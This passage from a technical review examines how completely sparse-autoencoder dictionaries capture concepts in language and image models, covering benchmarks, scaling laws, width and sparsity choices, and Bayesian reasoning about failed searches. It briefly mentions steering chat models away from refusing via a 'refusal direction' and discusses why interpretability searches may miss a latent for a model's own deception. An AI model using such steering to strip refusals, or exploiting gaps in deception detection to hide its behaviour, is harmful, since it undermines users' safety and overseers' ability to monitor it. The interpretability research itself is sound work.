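Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, turned this kind of test into a general method. They trained more than 500 SAEs on the original OthelloGPT and more than 500 on a chess model of the same design. The chess model was trained on 16 million human games and makes a legal move 99.8% of the time. Their list for chess has 768 properties, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, and their list for Othello has 128 because it leaves out empty squares. They also included strategic chess properties, such as the presence of a pin.

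Their main score, *coverage*, works like this:

1. Take one property, such as "there is a knight on f3".
2. Treat each latent as a detector that is on when its strength exceeds a fixed fraction of its maximum.
3. Compute the F1 of every latent for that property and keep the highest.
4. Repeat for every property, average the results, and choose the fraction that gives the best average.

Coverage gives partial credit, so a coverage of 0.5 doesn't mean half the properties have a latent. It also heavily penalizes splitting a property across latents. Suppose four latents each fire on a different quarter of the positions with a knight on f3, and nowhere else. Each has an F1 of 0.4, so the property contributes 0.4 to the average, even though the four together detect the knight perfectly.

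A second score, *board reconstruction*, accounts for such groups. For each property, 1,000 games are used to find all the latents that are right at least 95% of the time when they fire. The property is then predicted to hold whenever any of those latents is on, and the predictions are tested on another 1,000 games. The four knight latents would score 1. A dictionary that has split the properties up can therefore do badly on coverage but well on reconstruction, while one that has lost the information will do badly on both.

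The SAEs did find many recognizable properties. The latents that were right more than 95% of the time included one for a knight on f3, one for a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board, and one for moves that answer a check by creating a pin. Scores varied widely between the strategic properties. Low scores are partly due to the training method, since replacing the standard L1 sparsity penalty with one that counts small activations more heavily as training goes on improved both scores.

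*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* reports that SAEs on the trained models had much better coverage than the random-model baseline, so the matches are not just an accident of having many latents to choose from. But in OthelloGPT, the model's own neurons also did quite well without an SAE, so some of a dictionary's apparent success may come from information that was easy to find anyway.

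Coverage also can't be compared between the two games, because a latent that is always on, and so carries no information, can score much higher in Othello than in chess. Its F1 is 2p/(1 + p) for a property that holds in a fraction p of positions. A chess board has at most 32 pieces, so at most 32 of the 768 properties (about 4%) hold at once, and the latent scores about 0.08 on a property of that frequency. On a nearly full Othello board, close to half of the 128 properties hold, and the latent would score about 0.67 on a property that holds half the time.

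### The refusal direction

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports preliminary results on refusal, a concept of more practical interest than board squares. Arditi and colleagues had already identified a "refusal direction" in chat models, which researchers can use to steer the models towards or away from refusing requests. This evidence that the models have the concept doesn't depend on any SAE.

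The test is whether a dictionary can rebuild the refusal direction as a sum of a few interpretable decoder directions. SAEs trained on web text failed this test for Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model from Alibaba. The latent most closely related to refusal was coarse, and it steered the model less well than the refusal direction did. The researchers point out that either the dictionary lacks the relevant concepts or it has scattered them over many latents.

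*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports that a new SAE, trained on the same model's activations but on chat data, reconstructed the refusal direction effectively and produced better latents for steering. The model was the same for both SAEs, so its ability to represent refusal can't explain the difference.

The allocation model would predict this result. Text in which an assistant declines a request is presumably rare on the web and much more common in chat data, so a refusal latent lowers the training loss far more when the SAE is trained on chat data. The concept's frequency in the SAE's own training data is clearly what matters here, and the Claude 3 Sonnet experiment couldn't separate that from its frequency in the model's training data.

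One case can't show how often web-trained SAEs miss behaviour of this kind. There is also some evidence that dictionaries trained on a model before chat tuning already contain relevant latents, which start firing on harmful instructions after tuning. A refusal latent might therefore exist but have a label that describes what it did before tuning.

### Labelled text

For ordinary language models, the largest tests use collections of text that people have already labelled. The method, called *sparse probing*, finds the latent whose average strength differs most between texts with and without the concept, then trains a classifier on that latent alone. If the classifier is accurate, the latent is a good detector of the concept.

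Karvonen and colleagues use 35 such tasks in *SAEBench*. The tasks involve identifying the profession described in a biography, the product category and sentiment of an Amazon review, the language of a document, the programming language of a piece of code, and the topic of a news story. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, and the classifier's input is the latent's average strength over the whole text. The scores barely differed between dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

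Width may still affect recall. Most of these concepts are broad and common, and the frequency rule suggests that even a dictionary with 4,000 latents has room for many of them. The tests that found a strong effect of width used names that might occur once in a million tokens, and none of the 35 tasks involves anything that rare.

All of the SAEs did clearly better than a baseline that uses single entries of the model's activation vector as detectors, which scored 0.65 in the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The best single-latent scores came from SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200, which is outside the range that people normally use. This suggests that some of the errors at normal settings come from latents that don't activate when they should, though the benchmark doesn't test this directly.

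The measure is also noisy, and the noise could easily hide a small real effect of width. Karvonen and colleagues note that Gao and colleagues, who introduced this use of sparse probing for SAEs, called their own version "quite noisy" even with 61 tasks.

Leask and colleagues ran a similar test on their GPT-2 SAEs, which span a much larger range of widths, from 768 to 98,304 latents. They used eight datasets, again with a classifier limited to one latent. Accuracy neither rose nor fell consistently with width, and they describe the relationship as "complex and dataset dependent". This fits the mechanisms already described, because extra width can give one concept its own latent while splitting another across several latents, and an average over datasets would hide both changes.

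#### Latents against probes on raw activations

Sparse probing compares dictionaries with each other. To see how much a dictionary misses, you need to compare it with a probe that can use the entire activation vector.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* compares SAE latents with residual stream probes on answerability, meaning whether the model can recognize a question as answerable. It uses SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models and several datasets, some built for the purpose. The probes did better than the latents when the training and test questions came from the same domain. The latents performed inconsistently on questions from other domains.

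The probe's advantage within a domain shows that the activations contain usable information about answerability that the latents don't isolate. But it somewhat overstates what the latents miss, because part of the advantage may have nothing to do with answerability. The probe is trained on labels, so it can use anything that happens to separate the two classes in that dataset, such as the style of the unanswerable questions. The SAE is trained without labels, so nothing in its training favors such shortcuts.

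*SynthSAEBench* avoids this problem by using artificial activations. Probes outperformed the SAEs there too, and neither bad labels nor shortcuts in the data can explain the gap. The gap was fairly small, but the comparison covered only the most common features, which should have been the easiest for the dictionary to learn.

### Labelled images

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* varies width more systematically, using photographs instead of text. It uses the bird photographs mentioned earlier, with 312 labelled attributes, and a collection of everyday scenes with 80 labelled kinds of object. The researchers trained SAEs with between 128 and 4,096 latents on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. These SAEs are very narrow compared with those trained on language models.

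As in the chess test, each concept's score is the F1 of its best latent, and the scores are averaged over all concepts. A second version allows up to three latents per concept. It picks one, removes the photographs that latent accounts for, and looks for another that covers the rest. The concept counts as present if any of the chosen latents fires. This version scored consistently higher than using one latent, as you would expect if dictionaries often split a concept across several latents.

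#### Why an untrained SAE scores higher when it is wider

The researchers also scored SAEs with random, untrained weights and found that the scores still rose steadily as the number of latents grew from 128 to 4,096.

The reason is that the score takes the best match out of all the latents, and a larger dictionary offers more chances for a lucky one. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 photographs show striped birds, and that each latent fires on 100 photographs chosen at random. A typical latent will hit 10 of the striped birds, for an F1 of 0.10. A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, gives the score of the luckiest latent:

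| Random latents | Typical F1 | Expected best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 4,096 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

Without a correction, the wider dictionary would appear to represent stripes better, although neither dictionary represents them. The researchers therefore subtract the untrained SAE's score at the same width. Any test that searches for the best latent, including coverage and sparse probing, has this problem unless it chooses the latent on one set of examples and scores it on another.

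#### Results by width

After this correction, the effect of width on the bird attributes depended on the type of SAE. These are the results for CLIP when the score allowed up to three latents:

| Type of SAE | Effect of width on the corrected score |
|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Highest at 256 latents |
| BatchTopK | Highest at 512 |
| TopK | Highest at 2,048, lower at 4,096 |
| JumpReLU | Dips at 256, then rises up to 4,096 |

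All four types stayed well below linear probes at every dictionary width tested, so the image models' outputs contain much more information about these attributes than the latents isolate.

The early peaks may be due to the wider SAEs overfitting the bird photographs, which are a small dataset. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, the reconstruction error on new bird photographs rose with width. On the everyday scenes, which are more varied, scores for these two types levelled off or kept rising. For example, the Matryoshka SAE's score rose from 0.34 with 256 latents to 0.40 with 2,048 when the search could use up to ten latents per concept.

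#### Matches that are only correlations

A latent can match a concept's labels without detecting the concept. The latent that best matched "sports ball" in one SAE responded most strongly to tennis scenes, including one where no ball was visible. Counting such a match as a success overstates recall.

To catch such cases, the researchers used an image generator to change one thing in a photograph, such as making a bird's plain breast spotted, and checked whether the matched latents switched on or off with the change. In TopK SAEs on CLIP's outputs for the bird photographs, the score on this test peaked at a small width and then fell sharply, while the matching score kept rising. Many of the extra matches in the wider dictionaries were therefore probably correlations. The decline was milder with DINOv2, and Matryoshka SAEs on the bird photographs scored best at the largest widths, so wider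 dictionaries don't always do worse on this test.

Errors in the labels have the opposite effect. Some latents matched to "orange upperparts" fired on birds with orange underparts, and these firings count as false alarms. The latents detected orange but not its position on the bird. Whether this means the dictionary missed a concept depends on how finely the photographs' labellers divided up the concepts.

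### Differences between training runs

These results come from particular trained dictionaries, and another run with the same settings might miss different concepts. The evidence on how much runs differ looks contradictory. In the nine Pythia-160M SAEs described earlier, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in the other eight. But when Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same width, 94% of latents had a match.

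The two figures needn't agree, because the models and the SAEs were different. Leask and colleagues' criterion is also lenient in that several latents can share one match in the other dictionary. If one run has a single latent for base64 and the other has three similar ones, all three may count as matched.

Neither figure measures how often two runs miss the same *concepts*, which is what matters for recall. Suppose one run finds 60% of a list of concepts. If each run finds a random set of them, a second run should find 60% of those the first missed, for a total of 84%. If some concepts are always harder for the SAE to learn, the second run might add nothing.

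The misses in the 2024 Othello test were largely systematic, at least for that SAE. The experimenter trained it ten times, with different random starting weights and a different order of training data, and the runs repeatedly found latents for the same kinds of square, the corners and the ring around the centre. Squares in that ring are playable from the start of the game, which may make them more prominent in the activations. Training the SAE again would therefore have recovered few of the missing squares.

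### The results side by side

| Test | Latents | What the score measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| London boroughs, Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | Share with a latent whose label names the borough | About 60% |
| Board squares, OthelloGPT (2024) | 1,024 | Share with a latent whose AUROC is above 0.9 | 5%, or 18% after changes to the SAE and layer |
| Most common features, *SynthSAEBench* | 4,096 | Average F1 of the best latent | About 0.88, against 0.974 for probes |
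| 35 text tasks, Gemma 2 2B (Karvonen and colleagues) | 4,000 to 65,000 | Accuracy of a classifier using one latent | Little difference between widths |
| 8 text datasets, GPT-2 (Leask and colleagues) | 768 to 98,304 | Accuracy of a classifier using one latent | No consistent trend |
| Bird attributes, CLIP (*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*) | 128 to 4,096 | Average F1 of the best latents, minus the untrained score | Well below probes; best width depends on the type of SAE |

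Only the first two rows report recall in the strict sense, and averaging them would be meaningless because one list consists of rare names and the other of properties that hold a third of the time. The low figure for the squares probably has more to do with combined latents than with width, although the squares had one of the narrowest dictionaries in the table and the boroughs had the widest.

The other rows can't easily be converted into recall, because the result would depend on the cut-off. For example, if a concept is present in 5% of cases, and a latent fires on all of them but also on 10% of the remaining cases, the latent's AUROC is 0.95. It would count as a success by the Othello criterion, but about two-thirds of its activations are false alarms, and its F1 is only 0.51. Someone reading the examples that activate it most strongly might give it the right label, a vaguer one, or none.

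## How should the dictionary size be chosen?

The right dictionary size depends on what you want to find. Extra latents help with rare concepts, but they worsen absorption and can split a general concept across many latents. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the losses of many trained SAEs, show how best to use a fixed amount of computation, but they don't determine which size suits your purpose.

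### What scaling laws can settle

The compute needed to train an SAE is roughly proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps. Templeton and colleagues used each token only once, so more steps also meant more data. For a range of compute budgets, they looked for the combination of latents and steps with the lowest training loss. That loss fell approximately as a power law in the compute budget. The best number of latents and the best number of steps also grew as power laws, with the number of latents growing somewhat faster.

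This way of dividing the budget could leave too little data for rare concepts. Suppose, for illustration, that the best number of latents grows as the budget to the power 0.6 and the best number of steps as the budget to the power 0.4. With 100 times the budget, an SAE would have about 16 times as many latents but about 6 times as much data. By the one-over-alive-latents rule, the rarest concepts with their own latent would be 16 times rarer, so each would appear in the training data about 40% as many times. This may partly explain why 65% of the latents died in the widest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE, whose training length came from this kind of analysis.

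Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted similar laws to TopK SAEs on GPT-4. They scaled the squared error so that 1 means no better than always outputting the average activation. If C is the computation spent on the SAE, as a fraction of what it took to train GPT-4, the lowest achievable error is approximately

L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 · C^−0.084

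Increasing the computation C 10,000-fold, from a billionth to a hundred-thousandth, lowers the predicted error only from 0.41 to 0.24.

They fitted another law to SAEs trained until the error stopped improving. For n latents, of which k are active on each token, the error is

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

These are the errors that the formula gives for two widths and two values of k:

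| Active latents | 16,384 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| 128 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

Quadrupling the number of active latents lowers the error more than quadrupling the width. The last term in the formula doesn't depend on the width. At k = 32 it equals 0.20, so the formula predicts that even an infinitely wide SAE would leave a fifth of the variance unexplained. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain unstructured noise, or some structure that SAEs can't capture.

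#### Keeping latents alive

A larger dictionary is only useful if its latents stay alive, and Gao and colleagues found two changes to training that help. They start each latent with encoder weights that match its decoder direction, so that it initially detects the same direction it writes. They also add a loss term that trains some of the dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. This gives those dead latents a training signal, which they normally lack because they never fire.

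With these changes, their SAE with 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens, kept about 15 million latents alive. The Claude 3 Sonnet SAE that was twice as wide had fewer live latents.

### Why the lowest loss doesn't identify the right width

Choosing the width with the lowest reconstruction error usually means choosing the widest SAE you can train. Gao and colleagues argue that comparing errors across widths isn't fair, because a wider SAE can pass more information through the same number of active latents. For example, specifying one latent out of 16,384 takes 14 bits, while specifying one out of 65,536 takes 16. An infinitely wide SAE could have a latent for every possible direction. It would reconstruct each activation perfectly with a single active latent, but we would learn nothing from it about how the model organizes its activations.

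The training loss is also insensitive to rare concepts, as the allocation model showed. Templeton and colleagues consider the loss a useful proxy for dictionary quality, but have little confidence that it is the best proxy.

Reconstruction scores can also make an SAE look better than it is. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of their largest SAE, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. Yet the same SAE scores 98.2% on a common measure that compares this damage to the model's predictions with the damage from setting the activations to zero.

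For these reasons, they also evaluated the latents directly, using SAEs on GPT-2 Small. In wider dictionaries, the best single latent was generally better at detecting each of 61 labelled properties, and latents were easier to describe with simple patterns of tokens. By contrast, the sparse probing results described earlier showed no clear trend with width. Lucky matches, also described earlier, could explain part of this difference.

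#### Choosing by the share of alive latents

Some researchers choose a dictionary's width partly by the share of its latents in use, which can favour dictionaries that are too narrow for a search. *ELROND* chooses its narrowest dictionary, with 2,048 latents, because it had the highest share in use. But the widest dictionary had far more latents in use in total, and the total matters more when looking for an unusual direction.

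*Med-SegLens* (2026), a study of models that outline structures in medical images, uses more than one measure to choose dictionary size. It compares dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as wide as the activation vector. Latents were broader and less specific at 8 times, while at 32 times many were dead and splitting was excessive, so 16 times looked best.

*What Cohort INRs Encode and Where to Freeze Them* (2026) tests a grid of four dictionary widths, from 1,024 to 8,192 latents, and five sparsity levels, from k = 4 to k = 128, on networks that each store an image as a function from coordinates to colours. Reconstruction barely improved beyond 2,048 latents, but the paper uses 4,096, with k = 32, because latents in wider dictionaries responded to smaller parts of an image. At that width, many latents died if k was 16 or less.

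### Choosing the width together with L0

The best L0 depends on the width, so the two should be chosen together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show this with the 50-feature example described earlier, in which an average of 11 features are active at once. An SAE with 50 latents recovers the features correctly at an L0 of 11. An SAE with 25 latents should learn only the 25 most common features, of which an average of 7.6 are active at once. When they trained SAEs of this width at many values of L0, the latents were cleanest near 7.6. Some mixing remained even there, because the dictionary was too narrow to avoid hedging.

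Comparing widths at a single L0 can put one of them at a disadvantage. At an L0 of 11, the narrow SAE would have to activate 3.4 more latents per sample than there are active features for it to represent.

L0 should need a much smaller adjustment between wide dictionaries. By the one-over-alive-latents rule, the Nth most common feature occurs about once in N tokens. If extra latents go to new features, widening an SAE from N₁ to N₂ latents adds about ln(N₂/N₁) active latents per token. Going from 32,768 latents to 1,048,576 therefore adds about 3.5 active latents per token (ln 32). This is a rough extrapolation, but it suggests that an L0 that works at one of these widths will be close to right at the other.

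#### Finding a suitable L0

To find the best L0 when the true features are unknown, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose averaging the absolute cosine similarity between every pair of decoder directions. If many latents contain part of the same common feature, their directions become more alike and the average rises. In the artificial data, the average was lowest at the correct L0, including for the narrow SAEs.

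They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The average similarity rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers built on the latents also performed best at an L0 near 200 across more than 100 tasks, which supports using the similarity as a guide. But the similarity curve for Gemma was almost flat over a wide range of L0, so the similarity is better for ruling out an L0 that is too low than for finding the exact best value.

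The right L0 may differ between latents. At an L0 of 750, some of the SAE's latents seemed cleaner than at 200, while others seemed to mix more features together. JumpReLU SAEs handled a high L0 better than BatchTopK SAEs, probably because each JumpReLU latent has its own threshold.

Many published SAEs have an L0 well below 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that values under 100 were common on Neuronpedia, even for large models. If L0 is too low in these SAEs, a wider SAE with the same L0 could still have latents that mix features. In the toy experiments, SAEs that started training with too high an L0 still found the correct features when L0 was lowered gradually, but SAEs that started with too low an L0 never fully recovered.

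Gao and colleagues found that a higher L0 made latents harder to describe with simple token patterns, even where it made them better detectors of known properties. Both effects matter when you search for a concept, because you need a latent that detects the concept and a label that lets you recognize that latent.

### Widening the dictionary or changing the data

For very rare concepts, changing the SAE's training data can be far cheaper than widening the dictionary. Take a concept that occurs once in 10⁸ tokens of general text but once in 10⁵ tokens of specialised text. The one-over-alive-latents rule gives it an even chance of a latent in a dictionary with 10⁸ alive latents in the first case, and 10⁵ in the second. If the activation vector has 4,096 numbers, each latent needs 4,096 encoder weights and 4,096 decoder weights:

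| | General text | Specialised text |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the concept | Once in 10⁸ tokens | Once in 10⁵ tokens |
| Alive latents needed | 10⁸ | 10⁵ |
| Weights in the SAE | 8.2 × 10¹¹ | 8.2 × 10⁸ |
| Tokens needed to see the concept 1,000 times | 10¹¹ | 10⁸ |
| Latents times tokens | 10¹⁹ | 10¹³ |

If the concept is a thousand times more common, training therefore takes about a millionth as much compute. The SAE for general text would have hundreds of billions of weights, more than many of the language models that people study with SAEs.

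The estimate assumes that the rule holds for about eight times as many alive latents as the largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE has, that feature frequencies fall off in specialised text as they do in general text, and that no latents die. If 65% of them died, the general dictionary would need about 2.9 × 10⁸ latents. The 1,000 occurrences is a round number, since nobody knows how many occurrences an SAE needs.

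Typical training runs contain far fewer occurrences of such a concept. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains its SAEs on 500 million tokens by default, so a concept that occurs once in 10⁸ tokens would appear about five times. The concept would be hard to learn from so few examples at any width.

#### Specialised SAEs

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith describe a way to make an SAE for a narrow subject without collecting a large specialised corpus by hand. For physics, they did the following:

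1. Start with an SAE trained on general web text. Theirs had 16,384 latents and was for Gemma 2B, a small Google model.
2. Take a small sample of physics text, in this case about 9,200 tokens.
3. Search the general web text for passages similar to the sample. They collected 13.9 million tokens.
4. Continue training the SAE on those passages.

Searching by meaning worked better than searching by keywords, especially when the researchers tested the SAE on a different style of physics text. They compared the specialised SAE with a baseline, made by continuing to train the same SAE on general text. At the same sparsity, replacing the model's activations with the specialised SAE's output harmed the model's predictions about physics less than using the baseline's output did.

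One test of whether the specialised SAE had learned rarer concepts used lists of the ten tokens that each latent most strongly promoted as the model's next word. The specialised SAE's lists included more of the rare tokens in physics papers than the baseline's did. This is indirect evidence, because a latent can promote a word without reliably detecting the concept that the word names.

Another experiment compares the benefits of data and width more directly. The task was to remove gender information from a classifier that should identify people's professions. The researchers retrieved 8 million tokens using just five example biographies, and trained specialised versions of SAEs for Pythia-70M. They also made narrow SAEs by keeping only the first 4,096 of the 32,768 latents. These are the accuracies for whichever combination of gender and profession did worst:

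| SAEs | 32,768 latents | 4,096 latents |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 48.6% |
| Specialised | 88.5% | 78.8% |

The specialised SAEs with 4,096 latents did slightly better than the general ones with eight times as many, but the comparison exaggerates the benefit of specialised data. An SAE that has had latents removed after training performs worse than one trained from scratch at the smaller size, and the general SAEs didn't get the additional training. When the researchers also retrained the classifier, the difference between the two full-width versions shrank to half a percentage point.

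They also tried changing the loss to give more weight to badly reconstructed inputs. In place of the average loss, they used

(1/t) · ln(average of exp(t · loss))

where t controls the emphasis. If two inputs have losses of 1 and 3, the ordinary average is 2. This formula gives about 2.4 at t = 1 and 2.9 at t = 10, approaching the larger loss as t increases. An SAE can therefore gain more from representing something rare that it reconstructs badly. The resulting latents covered more of the rare tokens but were broader, so they gave less precise control over individual concepts.

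#### What a specialised dictionary loses

With the same number of latents, an SAE that represents more of one subject has fewer latents left for everything else. The physics experiments don't measure this loss, because both test sets consist of physics. In the refusal-direction study described earlier, an SAE trained on web text handled a concept from chat poorly, so a specialised SAE might do equally poorly on ordinary web text.

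A short period of further training may limit the loss. For the chat models in Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues took SAEs they had trained on ordinary text and continued training them on conversations, with real user prompts and replies generated by the Gemma models. They cite earlier results suggesting that most latents survive this kind of transfer. Keeping the original SAE as well avoids the loss entirely, because you can search both dictionaries.

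### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE contains several dictionaries of different widths, each nested inside the next. For example, the first 1,000 latents might form one dictionary, the first 10,000 another, and all 100,000 the largest. The training loss sums the reconstruction errors of all the dictionaries, so the first 1,000 latents have to reconstruct the activation reasonably well by themselves. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the narrower dictionaries tend to learn general latents that many inputs share, and the latents added later tend to be more specific.

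This discourages absorption. Recall the word "short", whose activation is s + t, where s is the "starts with S" direction and t is the "short" direction. Suppose that the inner dictionary has only a "starts with S" latent, and the full dictionary adds one for "short":

| On the word "short" | Active latents | Error of the full dictionary | Error of the inner dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | 2 | 0 | 1 |
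| With absorption | 1 | 0 | 2 |

An ordinary SAE has only the full dictionary, so absorption results in one fewer active latent without increasing the reconstruction error. In a Matryoshka SAE, absorption also increases the inner dictionary's error by 1, so it increases the total loss if the penalty for an active latent is below 1.

Nesting the dictionaries causes some hedging, because the inner dictionary is itself a narrow SAE. In the earlier hedging example, the best single latent mixed in 0.2 of the specific feature's direction. If the errors of the inner and full dictionaries count equally, the best compromise mixes in about 0.11. In an ordinary SAE with latents for both features, mixing in any would not help.

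The tests described earlier bear out the benefit for absorption, but nesting doesn't prevent every kind of miss, since sensitivity still fell with width.

*Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports that Matryoshka SAEs were less consistent between training runs than TopK SAEs. It compares several kinds of SAE on Pythia-160M, each trained more than once from different random starting points. In one set of dictionaries of the same width, at an L0 of 32, Matryoshka and TopK SAEs both explained 90% of the variance. The Matryoshka dictionaries had almost no duplicate latents, whereas the TopK ones averaged 15. But on a measure of how closely dictionaries from different runs matched, Matryoshka SAEs scored 0.71, compared with 0.84 for TopK. Repeating a search in a dictionary from another run is therefore especially useful with Matryoshka SAEs.

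A Matryoshka SAE also requires choosing the sizes of its inner dictionaries. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, a release for two Gemma 2 models and Gemma 3 1B, makes the inner dictionaries narrower than in the original Matryoshka work, with larger steps between them. This was meant to make the most common features easier to study. Someone interested in rare concepts might prefer to put more latents in the outer layers.

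Google also used Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* web page, this helps the SAEs detect more useful concepts. McDougall and colleagues are more cautious in their technical report. They list as open problems whether Matryoshka SAEs resolve feature splitting, and how to measure what narrower SAEs miss and how much it matters.

### Widths in released suites

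Most people use SAEs that someone else has trained, so their choice of width is limited to what is available. These are the residual stream SAEs in two recent suites:

| Suite | Layers | Widths | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | All | 16,000 and 256,000 | 10 and 100 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Four per model | 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million | 10, 50 and 150 |
| *Qwen-Scope*, ordinary models | All | 32,000, 64,000 or 80,000, depending on the model | 50 and 100 |
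| *Qwen-Scope*, mixture-of-experts models | All | 32,000 and 128,000 | 50 for the narrower, 100 for the wider |

Google generally recommends 64,000 or 256,000 latents for its SAEs. In its tests on Gemma 3 1B, wider SAEs and a higher L0 both improved reconstruction without much effect on how interpretable the latents were. By the one-over-alive-latents rule, a concept that occurs about once in 256,000 tokens would have an even chance of having its own latent in an SAE with 256,000 latents. Many familiar subjects occur at least that often, but most individual people and chemical compounds probably don't.

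The four layers with more widths are at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of each model's depth. These layers are best for comparing widths, because you can keep everything else about the SAEs the same. For one combination of width and L0, Google also released SAEs trained from several random starting points, so you can check how much a search result varies between training runs.

For ordinary models, *Qwen-Scope* sets the dictionary size in proportion to the number of dimensions in the activation vector. A model with 27 billion parameters therefore gets only 25% more latents than one with 9 billion, although it may well represent many more concepts. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error.

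The Qwen team also added wider SAEs to capture finer detail in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. But the wider SAEs have twice the L0 of the narrower ones, so you can't tell whether a difference between the two comes from width or sparsity.

### A procedure for choosing a width

The steps below apply both to choosing a published SAE and to training one.

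1. **Name the task.** A search for a rare name needs many alive latents. Detecting a broad property, such as the language of a text, may work equally well with a few thousand. If you want to remove a general concept from a model, a narrower dictionary may isolate it better.

2. **Estimate how often the concept occurs.** Count it in text like the SAE's training data, and include other ways of expressing it. Then multiply the frequency by the number of alive latents. If the result is well below 1 for every available width, look for an SAE trained on more relevant text, or train one.

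3. **Compare several widths on known concepts.** Choose concepts of the same kind as your target and about as common, and use linear probes to check that the model represents them at that layer. Then count how many have a latent in each dictionary. Keep L0 similar across widths, or try more than one value at each. Pick the best latent for each concept on one set of examples and test it on another, so that wider dictionaries don't benefit from lucky matches.

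4. **Report what you used.** Give the layer, the width, the number of alive latents and the size of the sample used to count them. Include the source and amount of the training data as well. Report the L0 that you measured, not just the target. *D-Scope* (2026), a study of image-generating models, chose its settings in short trial runs to give similar sparsity, but the fully trained SAEs still differed.

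Suppose hafnium occurs once in 2 million tokens of web text, and you want to find a latent for it in Gemma Scope 2. Even if every latent were alive, the frequency times the width would be 0.008 for the SAE with 16,000 latents, 0.13 for the one with 256,000 and 0.5 for the one with a million. The widest gives you the best chance, but it would probably lack latents for many equally rare elements. If hafnium occurs once in 20,000 tokens of chemistry papers, an SAE with 64,000 latents trained on those papers would have a product of 3.2, so it would be a better choice than any of the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs.

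## What can be concluded when no latent is found?

Suppose you search the widest Gemma Scope 2 dictionary for hafnium and find no latent. To conclude that the model doesn't represent hafnium, you have to assume that the search would have found a latent if the model did. That assumption can be wrong for many reasons. For example, the dictionary may be too narrow for the concept, or the latent may have a vague label.

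### Bayes' rule for a failed search

Three probabilities determine how much a failed search shows:

- p is the probability, before you search, that the model represents the concept at the layer you are studying.
- r is the recall, the probability that the search finds a latent if the model represents the concept.
- f is the false-match rate, the probability that the search returns a convincing latent if the model does not represent the concept.

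A search can come back empty because it missed a concept that the model represents, which has probability p(1 − r). It can also come back empty because there was nothing to find and no false match turned up, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − f). By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model represents the concept despite the failed search is

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If false matches never happen (f = 0), the formula gives these values:

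| Recall | Starting from p = 0.5 | Starting from p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.95 |

The two lower recalls in the table are close to the recalls for the London boroughs and for single squares in the 2024 Othello test. Starting from an even prior, a failed search is strong evidence that the model lacks the concept if the recall is 0.95, but it barely changes the probability if the recall is 0.05. A failed search divides the odds that the model represents the concept by (1 − f)/(1 − r), which is 20 for the highest recall, 2.5 for the middle one and 1.05 for the lowest.

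For concepts as rare as hafnium, recall is probably low even in the widest Gemma Scope 2 dictionary. If recall is 0.4, a failed search lowers the probability that the model represents the concept only from 0.5 to about 0.38.

For hafnium, p should probably start higher than 0.5. If the model can give the element's atomic number and main uses, it must represent hafnium somewhere, so p should be high unless you have reason to think that this layer is the wrong place to look. If p starts at 0.95, the same failed search lowers it to 0.92.

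False matches weaken the evidence further, because a search that often returns a latent for absent concepts will sometimes return one for present concepts by luck. With a recall of 0.6 and a false-match rate of 0.2, the probability that the model has the concept after a failed search is 0.33, compared with 0.29 if there were no false matches. If the false-match rate equals the recall, the search provides no evidence, since it succeeds equally often whether or not the model has the concept.

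Searching a second dictionary may help only a little, because it may miss the same concepts as the first. If there is a 0.5 chance that the model represents a concept, and a dictionary with a recall of 0.6 has no latent for it, that chance falls to 0.29. A failed search of a second dictionary with the same recall lowers it to 0.14 if the two dictionaries miss concepts independently, but leaves it at 0.29 if they always miss the same ones.

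### Recall does not carry over to other concepts

Recall depends on the dictionary, the search method and the kind of concept. The 60% figure is for place names in an SAE with 34 million latents. Applying it to a concept like deception would assume that a latent for deception is about as easy to find as one for a borough.

Researchers can look for a borough's latent by writing a prompt that ends with the borough's name and checking which latents are active on the last token. They can't do the same for deception, because no particular token marks it and a deceptive answer usually reads like an honest one. A search that uses stories about liars may therefore find a latent for the topic of lying but miss one that fires when the model itself deceives someone.

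A broad concept like deception may also have many narrow latents, such as ones for lies in fiction, financial fraud and hidden code. Finding one would be easy, but it might not be the one that matters. Recall for deception could therefore be higher or lower than 60%, and we can't infer which from the result for the boroughs.

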